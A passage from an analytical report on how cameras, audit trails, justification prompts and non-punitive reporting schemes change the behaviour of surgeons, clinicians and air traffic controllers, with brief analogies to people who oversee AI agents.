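| Share who thought a change unlikely | Video only | Video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| In how they behave during surgery | 58% | 34% |
| In their surgical methods | 83% | 75% |

Trainees were more likely than specialists to expect to behave differently, especially when sound was recorded (71% versus 57%). Among specialists, the least experienced objected to recording for quality purposes more often than the most experienced. Similarly, newer members at the Federal Reserve changed their behaviour more than established colleagues once they knew about the transcripts.

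These answers are predictions, and people may be poor judges of how a camera would affect them. Surgeons may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they would operate differently on camera, since this could imply that they are careless now. Van de Graaf and colleagues report that their own earlier study found that video had a negligible effect on behaviour. Only 28% of the people they contacted answered the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

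Opinions in France are more negative. For *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 699 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses in 2023 and 2024. About 81% thought recorders would help with education and training, but 80% expected more stress and 82% feared superiors would use them for surveillance and control. About 77% feared someone would use the data against professionals in a legal dispute, and 59% said they would feel mistrustful working in a room with a recorder.

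Only 77 of these 699 people had personal experience of a recorder, so most were imagining one. Experience could ease their fears or confirm them. But even mistaken fears can affect behaviour, as in Rocinha, where police officers with cameras registered fewer incidents although hardly anyone watched the footage.

Written safeguards might not reassure everyone either. Nearly all respondents wanted clear rules about who owns the data and how others may use it, but only 53% of the surgical staff and 38% of the anaesthesia staff thought preventive measures could avoid the risks. Many of the rest may want rules but doubt that a hospital would follow them after a patient died.

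Slosse and colleagues also surveyed 132 patients, and 85% supported the recorders. Among patients who had suffered complications, 70% endorsed using the recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47% of the others. The researchers reached patients through patient associations, and more than a third had had complications, so French patients in general may be less enthusiastic. Still, most of the patients with complications endorsed legal use of the recordings, which more than three-quarters of the staff feared.

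### Unplugged cameras

MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* reports that staff at some hospitals sabotaged the recorders, for example by unplugging cameras, and that some people refused to work in rooms that had them. It also reports that staff can take up to six months to get used to the cameras.

These hospitals had installed a system that blurs faces and isn't meant to assign blame, but some staff evidently didn't trust that. They may also have objected because staff undress patients and talk about their own private lives in operating rooms, so wanting the camera off doesn't prove that someone wants to hide a mistake.

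Researchers in Britain who recorded 42 operations between 2010 and 2013 saw no sign in their footage that staff responded badly to the cameras, though the staff knew the recording was for research. The footage also can't show how they would have behaved without a camera, so it is better evidence against open hostility than against small changes in behaviour.

Staff can control the record by sabotaging the cameras, but the hospital can at least see that the recording is missing. It is much harder to notice that a nurse has stopped mentioning doubts. A hospital that judges acceptance only by whether the cameras stay plugged in could therefore miss the more harmful reaction.

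### South Korea's cameras for patients

South Korea's parliament amended the Medical Service Act in 2021, and since 25 September 2023 hospitals have had to install cameras in operating rooms where patients are unconscious. According to Asia Economy's *Mandatory Installation of CCTV in Hospital Operating Rooms Starting from the 25th*, the hospital must record the operation if the patient or a guardian requests it, and staff have no right to refuse.

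The hospital can refuse to record only on grounds set out in law, which include emergencies, especially dangerous operations and serious interference with the training of junior doctors. It can record sound only if the patient and all the staff involved agree. It must store the video for at least 30 days, and can generally release it only to courts, investigators or the agency that mediates medical disputes, unless everyone recorded consents. South Korea's 30-day minimum is usually about the longest that North American hospitals will keep a recording. On the first day of the law, patient groups were already asking for longer storage to help with disputes, according to Asia Economy's *Pre-Implementation Adjustments?*.

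The law is partly a response to misconduct that a learning-oriented recorder isn't designed to catch. Kim (2022), in *Installation of CCTVs in Operating Rooms, How Should We Prepare?*, gives one reason for the law as "ghost surgery", in which someone other than the surgeon the patient chose operates while the patient is unconscious. Public support for cameras grew after the case of Kwon Dae-hee, who bled heavily during jaw surgery in 2016 and later died. Kwon's mother used the clinic's own footage to find out what had happened.

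Cameras are well suited to deterring ghost surgery, because even a wide view of the room can show who operated. They are less suited to judging whether a surgeon's decision was reasonable, which may depend on details the footage doesn't show. The law could therefore reduce ghost surgery and still make honest surgeons more defensive.

The Korean Medical Association warned that cameras might lead staff to avoid active treatment, according to Asia Economy's *Mandatory Operating Room CCTV from the 25th*. Suppose an operation reduces a patient's risk of dying from 20% to 5%. Out of 100 such patients, an average of 5 die if the surgeon operates and 20 die if the surgeon declines, but only the operations may be on video. A surgeon who expects blame only for deaths after surgery therefore has a reason to turn these patients away. The exemption for dangerous operations weakens this argument, because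 hospitals can refuse to record some of the cases in which surgeons would be most tempted to protect themselves.

Asia Economy's *Installation of Operating Room CCTV, 93% of Doctors Oppose* reports that the association also announced a survey in which 93.2% of doctors opposed the law and 55.7% said they intended to close their operating rooms. The survey is good evidence that doctors disliked the law but poor evidence of what they would do, because the association was campaigning against the law and doctors who wanted to stop it had a reason to threaten drastic action. *Doctors’ perception on the infringement of basic rights* (2023), a study in the association's journal, compares surveys from July 2021 and September 2023, but both took place before the law came into force.

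Earlier that month, the association and the Korean Hospital Association had challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it violates physicians' personal rights (The Korea Times, *Doctors' associations file constitutional petition over surveillance camera mandate in operating rooms*, 2023). Privacy concerns have some basis. In October 2026, South Korean police were investigating the renewed spread of surveillance videos from hospitals and clinics on foreign pornography sites (Yoon, *Hospital treatment, changing-room videos recirculate on overseas porn sites*, 2026). Nothing shows that these videos came from cameras installed under the law, but patients and staff who hear about them may still become more reluctant to be filmed.

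No court ruling on the challenge has come to light, nor have national figures on how often patients request recordings or any study of surgical outcomes. The only usage figures come from a voluntary scheme that Gyeonggi Province introduced in 2018. Six hospitals there filmed 2,850 of 4,239 operations with patients' consent, Lee reports in *Lee Jae-myung's 'Operating Room CCTV' Patient Consent Surpasses 67%*. Recording could be less common under the national law, because requesting it takes more effort than agreeing to an offer, and some patients may fear offending their surgeon.

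Finding out whether Korean surgeons became more defensive will be difficult even with better data. Five months after the law took effect, in February 2024, thousands of trainee doctors walked out in a dispute over medical school places, so a drop in risky operations that year could have had nothing to do with cameras. Comparing recorded with unrecorded operations would also be misleading if patients who are worried or have more serious conditions request recordings more often, and it would leave out patients whom surgeons had declined to treat. A better study would follow everyone referred for a risky operation, whether or not they had it, and compare hospitals that had cameras before the law with those that had to install them.

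## How do clinicians behave when their records can be used against them?

Clinicians are sometimes more careful when a record can be used against them, but they also provide some medical care mainly to protect themselves, and they fill many required fields with text that means little. Their behaviour seems to depend largely on how often the record requires an answer and whether anyone is likely to read it. Medical records are closer than operating-room video to the record an engineer leaves when approving an agent's requests. Video shows what a team did, while a medical record mostly contains what clinicians chose to type, plus a log of their clicks.

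### What an audit trail stores and how lawyers use it

An electronic health record is the software in which clinicians write notes, order drugs and read test results. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that the software's audit trail covers every interaction with a patient's record, even just opening it. Hospitals have traditionally used these logs to look for security breaches, but lawyers use them to check a clinician's account. If a doctor's note says that they checked a blood test before sending a patient home, but nobody opened the result until the next morning, the log contradicts the note. If the doctor did open the result before then, the log can't show whether they read it properly.

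*Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes the case of Jose Vargas, who had surgery on a clubfoot in 2012, developed gangrene and needed an amputation. The hospital handed over the medical record but objected to producing the audit trail, which Vargas's side wanted so they could check that the record was complete. In 2019, a New York appeals court ordered the hospital to produce the audit trail.

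Audit trails are good at exposing changes made after a bad outcome. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a case in which a doctor sent home a patient with chest pressure, who died of a blood clot in the lungs the next day. The log showed that the doctor had afterwards added to the chart that the patient had declined an electrocardiogram. In another case, the delay in diagnosing a toddler's hernia may have been reasonable, but before the trial someone deleted a note about the child's vomiting, and the deletion contributed to a $3.28 million verdict.

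A clinician who knows about such cases has a strong reason not to alter a record later. They have much less reason to avoid making a false entry at the right time, because the log records when someone typed a sentence but not whether it was true.

Victoroff (2012), in *Electronic health records*, points out that an electronic signature becomes ambiguous when software fills in part of the text, because it could mean that the doctor wrote the note, agreed with it or merely logged in. The record can also omit good decisions. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, which describes a trial of warnings about blood thinners, reports that when a prescriber corrected a wrong order, the system kept only the corrected version. The researchers had to redesign the data capture to see the mistakes that the warnings had prevented.

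### A written reason for prescribing antibiotics

The best evidence that a written record can make clinicians more careful comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for flu, bronchitis and other infections the drugs won't help. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months. All 248 clinicians also received education about the prescribing guidelines.

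The first intervention, accountable justification, asked clinicians to type a reason when they prescribed an antibiotic against the guidelines. The reason appeared in the patient's record. If a clinician left the box empty, the record displayed "no justification given". The second, suggested alternatives, offered other treatments on the screen. The third, peer comparison, sent clinicians monthly emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues with the lowest rates.

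The table shows the share of visits that ended in an inappropriate prescription. The follow-up study calculated its rates separately, so its starting figures don't exactly match the trial's final figures.

| Intervention | During the 18-month trial | In the 12 months afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 24.1% to 13.1% | 14.2% to 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% to 5.2% | 6.1% to 10.2% |
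| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% to 6.1% | 7.4% to 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% to 3.7% | 4.8% to 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had the justification box and by 11 points among those who received only education. Meeker and colleagues estimated that the box reduced prescribing by 7 points and peer comparison by 5. The effect of suggested alternatives was not statistically significant.

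A year after the trial, the practices that had used the justification box no longer differed from those that had received only education, according to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). The effect of peer comparison partly lasted. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' explanation that the peer-comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, while the box depended on a prompt. But the effect of feedback can also fade. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that in a different programme, covering 29 practices, antibiotic prescribing for respiratory illness fell from 35.2% to 23.0% while clinicians received education and peer comparison. It rose to 28.9%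 in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing almost half of the improvement.

Jason Doctor, one of the researchers on the antibiotic trial, said in *Durable change in antibiotic prescribing requires long-term interventions* (Infectious Disease News, 2017) that clinics should leave such measures in place because they cost little. This is sensible advice if clinicians keep responding to them, but the clinicians in the trial had volunteered, and others might respond less.

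The justification box may also have worked because clinicians had to explain prescribing an antibiotic but not withholding one, which added effort and possible embarrassment to only one of the two choices. In the threshold model, this should make people prescribe less whether or not they think harder. This bias was useful here because overprescribing was the main problem. It would be harmful if clinicians were already withholding antibiotics from patients who needed them.

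A similar box for opioids had less certain results. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, randomised 48 practices and followed 22,616 patients with acute pain who hadn't taken opioids in the past year. The box reduced the odds of an opioid prescription by an estimated 26%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. For emails comparing clinicians with their peers, the estimated reduction was 40%, but it was just as large before the first email went out. Clinicians may have changed their habits because they knew the emails were coming, or the groups may have differed from the start.

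The health systems had asked the researchers not to display "no justification given" when a clinician left the opioid box empty. This removed some of the embarrassment that may have made the antibiotic box effective. Kraemer and colleagues also couldn't rule out that clinicians had avoided the alerts by entering different diagnoses, which would improve the figures without reducing prescribing.

### Hand washing under individual monitoring

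Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied hand washing, a routine duty that clinicians often neglect. They used data from 71 hospital units where a radio-tag system tracked whether each staff member followed the hand-washing rules. Compliance rose substantially once individual monitoring began, especially in units that had already been doing well.

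The data covered three and a half years, in which compliance first rose and then gradually declined. Several units stopped monitoring individuals, and their compliance fell below its pre-monitoring level. Monitoring may have weakened staff's earlier reasons for washing their hands, for example if they came to see handwashing as something they did for the system. But the researchers didn't randomly assign units to stop, and the units that did may also have had managers who had lost interest in hygiene.

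Staff don't necessarily object to being identified. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines* (Rezk, Stenmarker and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with staff at a Swedish hospital where colleagues regularly observed their hygiene. Many wanted more direct, individual feedback instead of group results. The observers were mostly assistant nurses, who found it hard to correct surgeons and sometimes received patronising replies. The interviews were about feedback from colleagues, and a nurse who welcomes that may feel differently about a permanent file that a manager can use for discipline.

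### How much defensive medicine is there?

Defensive medicine means giving or avoiding care mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or complaint. A doctor may order a scan that the patient doesn't need, or turn away a patient who is likely to do badly. Surveys suggest that most doctors practise defensive medicine at least occasionally, but studies of changes in legal liability find fairly small effects on the total amount of care.

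In *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* (Assefa, Teferi and colleagues, 2023), 74% of 236 surgeons reported practising defensively. About 60% had avoided high-risk procedures and 52% had ordered unnecessary tests. But the survey counted any defensive act, however rare, and two-thirds of those who reported such acts said they rarely did them. In earlier surveys cited in the paper, the share of doctors practising defensively ranged from 6.7% to 99.8%, depending on the country. Differences in the questions could explain much of that range.

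Fear of litigation was named as a reason for acting defensively by 97% of the Ethiopian sample, though only three of the surgeons had lost a legal dispute. Like the police officers in Rocinha, the surgeons may be responding to blame they expect but have hardly ever experienced. They also have more to lose than many colleagues abroad, because neither insurers nor hospitals pay compensation on their behalf.

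*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared older Americans with serious heart disease in states that did and didn't limit malpractice liability. Reforms that directly reduced liability pressure on doctors lowered hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military health system, where active-duty soldiers can't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Family members treated there can sue, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. When the military closed hospitals on its bases, some soldiers moved into civilian care and gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

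This is close to the comparison that matters for blame-oriented recording. Doctors write medical records whether or not the patient can sue, so the main difference is how someone could use the record. Some blame remains even when the patient can't sue, because a military doctor can still face an internal review or lose a promotion.

Other research doesn't find that lower liability reduces care. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2017) studied nine states that adopted limits on malpractice payments between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending on older patients didn't change significantly, and spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%. A possible explanation is that doctors became more willing to perform risky procedures they had previously avoided. If so, liability had led doctors to avoid some care as well as provide extra care, and total spending can't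 measure defensive medicine because the two effects partly cancel out.

The surveys and the causal estimates can both be right. If nine in ten doctors order one unnecessary test a month, almost all of them practise defensive medicine, but spending hardly changes.

### When surgeons' death rates became public

Publishing surgeons' results holds them accountable, but the easiest way for them to improve those results may be to choose healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying, so two die on average. Accepting ten more patients with a 20% risk adds two expected deaths and raises the expected death rate from 2% to 3.6%. Official reports adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon can often see risks that the adjustment leaves out.

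New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared older heart patients in those states with those elsewhere. It found that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, which suggests that surgeons and hospitals were selecting them. The number of bypass operations rose, so surgeons didn't simply operate less. Costs also rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

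Later studies disagree about how general this is. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) studied procedures to open blocked arteries after a heart attack. About 38% of patients received one in states that published results, compared with 43% elsewhere, but overall death rates were similar. If doctors in the reporting states had mostly refused patients who would have benefited, deaths should have been higher there, so some of the procedures they didn't perform may have been futile.

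In England, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) found no sign that bowel cancer surgeons avoided risky patients after their individual results became public. The predicted risk of the patients they operated on stayed about the same, and fewer of them died. The published results covered only planned operations, so surgeons could have relabelled risky ones as emergencies, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

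The type of surgery could explain some of the disagreement. A cardiologist can often offer a heart patient drugs instead of a procedure, whereas a surgeon who declines to remove a tumour may have little else to offer. It seems that publishing outcomes can lead surgeons to avoid risky patients, but doesn't always.

### Reasons typed to dismiss a warning

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and it often asks for a reason when they override a warning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million warnings issued over two and a half years at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95% of them. They typed their own reason in 13,461 cases, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

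Doctors used the menu far more often. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43%. The second option looks like a reason but contains no information, since a physician approves every override.

A doctor can type a meaningless reason for a sound decision. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overridden warnings and judged that doctors had been right to override 79% of them. Overrides were least often appropriate for newly recorded drug allergies, at 16 of 37. A manager who disciplined doctors for typing nonsense would therefore punish many sound decisions and could miss dangerous ones that had a plausible explanation.

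*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports the same habit in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023. Physicians told the researchers that they often expected the false alarms and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, so most of the warnings may have been unnecessary. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the warnings where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, which suggests that after so many false alarms they had learned to dismiss real ones too.

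When clinicians give reasons for overriding a warning, the plausible reasons can be less accurate than the empty ones. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared clinicians' reasons for overriding drug interaction warnings with patients' charts. They chose the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, so the results probably don't describe clinicians in general.

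| Reason in the log | What the chart review looked for | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | The recommended test, ordered in time | 35.5% |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | A changed dose or suitable monitoring | 60% |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time on both drugs | 80.8% |
| "Other", with no explanation | A possible reason in the notes | 87.5% |

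The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is easier to find some possible reason in the notes than to find a specific test. Clinicians may also have meant to monitor the patient and forgotten. Still, a promise to monitor takes no effort to select, and nobody checks it at the time. "Will monitor" is among the most frequent override reasons in the 23 studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed.

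This makes it risky to treat a doctor's sensible reasons for overriding an alert as evidence that they read it carefully. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about managing high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it mostly promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The researchers inferred that these doctors had understood the advice and had good reasons to wait, which may be true, but the promises alone can't establish it.

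### Notes compared with what doctors and nurses did

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers with audio recorders followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations. The doctors believed the study was about how they used their time. Their notes typically covered symptoms in 14 parts of the body, but the recordings typically covered five. The observers could confirm 38.5% of the symptom reviews and 53.2% of the physical examinations in the notes.

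The table shows how many of the examinations in the notes were not confirmed by the observers. Most of these unconfirmed examinations mattered little for the patient's problem.

| Patient's complaint | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, genitals and urinary tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
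| Digestive, genital or urinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

So the doctors usually did examine the abdomen of a patient with stomach pain, but also wrote that they had looked in the patient's ears when they hadn't. Berdahl and colleagues link this to American billing rules, which tied payment to the length of such lists, and to software that fills them in automatically. The false entries probably had more to do with money than blame. But a lawyer who reads the note years later can't easily tell which examinations took place. Three of the 12 doctors withdrew their data when they learned the study's true purpose, so the full group's notes may have been less accurate than these figures suggest.

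Copying makes the problem worse. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia found that about half of the text in more than 100 million notes at one American health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Much of the repeated text may be accurate, but a reader can't tell whether the doctor rechecked a copied finding.

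Nurses describe more deliberate falsification in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital. One recorded every patient in eight rooms as lying on the left side at ten o'clock and on the right side at noon. Another marked blood transfusions as finished at the required time while the blood was still running. The nurses also knew their leader's login and used it to correct old entries, so the audit trail attributed those corrections to the leader.

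Heavy workloads explain some of this, and not all of it was selfish. Some nurses exaggerated a patient's risk score so that a doctor would authorise restraints the nurses thought the patient needed. These accounts come from a few people at one hospital, so they show how staff can falsify records but not how often it happens.

It is harder to tell how often clinicians write notes with a possible lawsuit in mind, because a detailed note can both inform a colleague and protect its author. Half of the Ethiopian surgeons said they had sometimes written excessively in a patient's chart, which the survey counted as defensive. The extra text may help a surgeon in court, but the next doctor has to search through it for the important information.

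### Why one box worked and another filled with noise

The antibiotic box and the Riyadh warnings both asked doctors to explain a doubtful prescription, but the warnings came far more often. The Riyadh hospitals' software produced about 4,700 a day, or more than three for every inpatient drug order. Few people can write a thoughtful reason at that rate. But a rare request doesn't guarantee an effect. In the opioid trial, the alert interrupted prescriptions only 447 times among 525 clinicians, and the effect of its justification box was uncertain, partly because there were so few prescriptions to prevent.

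The boxes also differed in who might read the answer. In the antibiotic trial, colleagues could see the reason, or its absence, in the patient's record. In Riyadh, doctors evidently didn't expect anyone to object to "CCCC". The weaker result for opioids fits this explanation, since an empty box left no visible label. But the two trials also differed in the drug, the patients and how often doctors already prescribed it.

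The relevance of a warning probably matters as well. The antibiotic prompt appeared when a prescription conflicted with a fairly clear guideline, whereas many allergy warnings were about drugs the patient had already taken safely. The blood-thinner trial used only warnings based on clear expert agreement, and prescribers changed their order after 34% of them.

Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *When Nudges Don't Budge*, examined comments that clinicians could choose to leave on software alerts. The alerts suggested less aggressive treatment for older patients with diabetes, and clinicians commented on only 779 of 67,412. These comments were much more informative than the ones in Riyadh. In 308 of them, clinicians disagreed with the guideline, often because the patient was doing well, and in 125 they explained that somebody else was managing the patient's diabetes. The alerts improved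 adherence to the guideline by about 5 percentage points in an early test at two clinics, according to *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026), but had no significant effect in the full trial. The optional comments explained some of the reasons, which single letters typed into a compulsory box could not have done.

None of these trials varied frequency, audience and relevance separately, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes. The antibiotic trial also measured what clinicians prescribed, not the quality of their reasons. A company that wants engineers to explain why they approve an agent's requests could try adding a text box for a few consequential actions and having a colleague read the answers. If the box appears two hundred times a day and nobody reads the answers, engineers will probably type filler such as "CCCC".

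## Do people report more honestly when they are protected from punishment?

People in aviation seem to report more of their own mistakes when the law protects them from punishment. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers reported about three times as many cases of aircraft getting too close together after a 2001 reform. It is much harder to establish whether the extra reports prevented accidents.

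A doctor has to write a note about every patient, but an air traffic controller who briefly lets two aircraft get too close may be able to say nothing. Controllers are also more like overseers of AI agents than surgeons or truck drivers are, because their job is to watch, approve and correct what others do.

### How NASA's confidential reports work

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007) says the crash led to the first American system for reporting such dangers before they kill anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the system in 1975 but soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that a third party could keep reporters anonymous, which would encourage more people to report.

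A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form describing what happened. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name, which NASA staff can use to ask further questions. They then stamp the strip and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

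The FAA may still hear about the same event from someone else, and it can then find that the reporter broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

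A pilot who strays into restricted airspace and files a report with NASA that evening can keep their licence even if radar identifies the aircraft. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report mistakes that somebody else may have noticed, but not mistakes that nobody else could know about, so NASA's reports probably contain too few of those.

### Flight data and cockpit voice recordings

Airlines can also learn from flights that nobody reports. Many copy data from the aircraft after ordinary flights and use software to find events such as an approach that was too fast. Usually only a few people, often including a representative of the pilots' union, can look up who was flying and ask the crew what happened. American regulations bar the FAA from using data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

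Cockpit voice recordings have separate protections. American accident investigators can't release the audio to the public, but can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The FAA can't use a recording to fine a pilot or suspend their licence. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the release of the audio if the transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, but can limit who hears it. Hospitals with operating-room recorders rely more on deleting the video within about a month.

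### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal what people had reported. By 1998, according to Christensen, who worked for the regulator, it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996.

Danish air traffic controllers had faced prosecution, fines and licence suspensions for their mistakes. In 2000 the head of their association said on national television that they were hiding some of them because they feared punishment. Parliament unanimously passed a new law the following year. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who led incident investigations at Naviair, the controllers' employer, wrote the original account of these events, which appears in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents*, compiled by Hayhurst and Holloway (2003).

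The law protects controllers, pilots and other licence holders from prosecution and discipline over an event if they report it within 72 hours. This protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. People who fail to report can be fined, and revealing what someone reported is also an offence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller must also report it to be protected, so each has a reason to report without waiting to see whether the other does.

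| Reports by Danish controllers | Year before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 980 in the first year |
| Aircraft too close together | About 15 | 40–50 a year, two years later |

Nørbjerg points out that the two totals in the first row aren't comparable, because the reform also required controllers to report many kinds of event that they previously didn't have to. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an aviation industry guide, repeats the apparent 65-fold increase without this warning. The second row is a fairer comparison because controllers already had to report the cases it counts before 2001.

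Controllers are unlikely to have become three times as likely to make this mistake within two years, so most of the increase probably came from more honest reporting. But nobody knows how many cases went unreported. If there were 60 cases a year throughout, the share that controllers reported rose from 25% to about 75%. If there were 200, the share rose from 7.5% to about 23%. Nørbjerg thought it unrealistic to expect that controllers were reporting everything after two years.

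Immunity may not be the only reason reporting increased. Naviair also briefed every controller, kept the reports locked away from managers and told the people who filed them what its investigators had found. Pilots also filed more reports. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations, though this figure also compares an old form with a new one.

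Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic as Denmark, and its controllers filed around 1,000 reports a year without any legal immunity. Prosecutors could use the reports, and journalists could obtain them. In 2000 a television network broadcast a recording of controllers misunderstanding the crew of an aircraft that had been struck by lightning. The broadcast infuriated Swedish controllers, but Nørbjerg writes that it did relatively little damage to the reporting system, which was more than 15 years old. Staff expectations of punishment therefore seem to affect reporting more than the law itself does, and legal protection may matter most where people have already seen colleagues punished.

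### What the Danes did with the reports

Shortly after the reform, a Scandinavian Airlines jet in Milan hit a small business jet that had entered the runway without permission. Naviair looked through its new reports and found that controllers had already described 40 cases of aircraft or vehicles entering Danish runways when they shouldn't have. A task force then found that some Danish airports also had confusing signs and lighting, and Naviair had these corrected as far as possible. This would have been difficult without the reports, since none of the 40 cases had caused an accident that would have led to an investigation.

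The regulator also ran a campaign about runways in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for private aviation show 23 runway incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003 and then a steady fall to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have made pilots report more incursions at first and commit fewer later. A general decline in reporting probably doesn't explain the fall, because the regulator received an average of about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, similar to the 3,617 in 2002. But private pilots in particular may have become less willing to report.

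This evidence does not show that the law reduced accidents in Denmark. Serious accidents are so rare in a small country that even a large improvement could go unnoticed for years. It is more reasonable to judge the reform by whether it uncovered hazards that someone then removed, and the Milan case suggests it did.

Nørbjerg warns that the safest companies can at first look like the most dangerous ones because their staff report more. A company that starts to protect people who oversee AI agents from punishment should expect to look less safe at first to anyone who judges safety by the number of reports. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of reported mistakes will have a reason to discourage reporting.

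### When a computer detects the error

American controllers who guide aircraft at high altitude have worked under automatic error detection for many years, and an FAA (2002) order already had a chapter on the programme. The software uses radar data to find aircraft that have come closer together than the rules allow, so a controller can't hide such an error by staying silent.

Controllers may protect themselves by leaving more space between aircraft than necessary. Suppose aircraft approach a runway at 150 knots, three nautical miles apart. One lands every 72 seconds, or 50 an hour. If the controller adds half a mile to avoid triggering an alert, the gap grows to 84 seconds and only about 43 can land each hour. This would be defensive behaviour in the sense of the threshold model, because the controller is blamed for an error while passengers bear the delay. It is plausible, but no known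 study has measured whether controllers did this.

There is better evidence that people reclassified errors. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) describes investigations in 2005 and 2008 at the facility that handles approaches to Dallas/Fort Worth. Managers there had recorded controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as "non-events" to keep the facility's error count down. The misreporting was by managers, not by the controllers whose work was being recorded. The facility wasn't one of the high-altitude centres, but automatic detection would only partly solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide whether an alert reflected a real error and who caused it.

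Officials can also reclassify events in good faith. In August 2011, 157 aircraft took off or landed at Charlotte while a disabled airliner was slightly inside the runway's protected area. Senior FAA officials decided that this hadn't compromised safety and removed all 157 events from the count. Reported errors for that year were therefore almost unchanged from the year before, instead of about 9% higher.

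### Did American controllers become more honest?

The FAA began to move away from punishing controllers in 2008, when it launched a voluntary, non-punitive reporting programme with their union, NATCA. According to the union's *ATSAP* page, the programme was fully in place by 2010. In July 2009 the FAA stopped naming controllers in official error reports, according to AIN's *Controller Error Reporting changed* (2009). State Aviation Journal's *New FAA Safety Culture Reflected in Operational Error Reporting* reports that the FAA also no longer automatically removed controllers from their position after an error.

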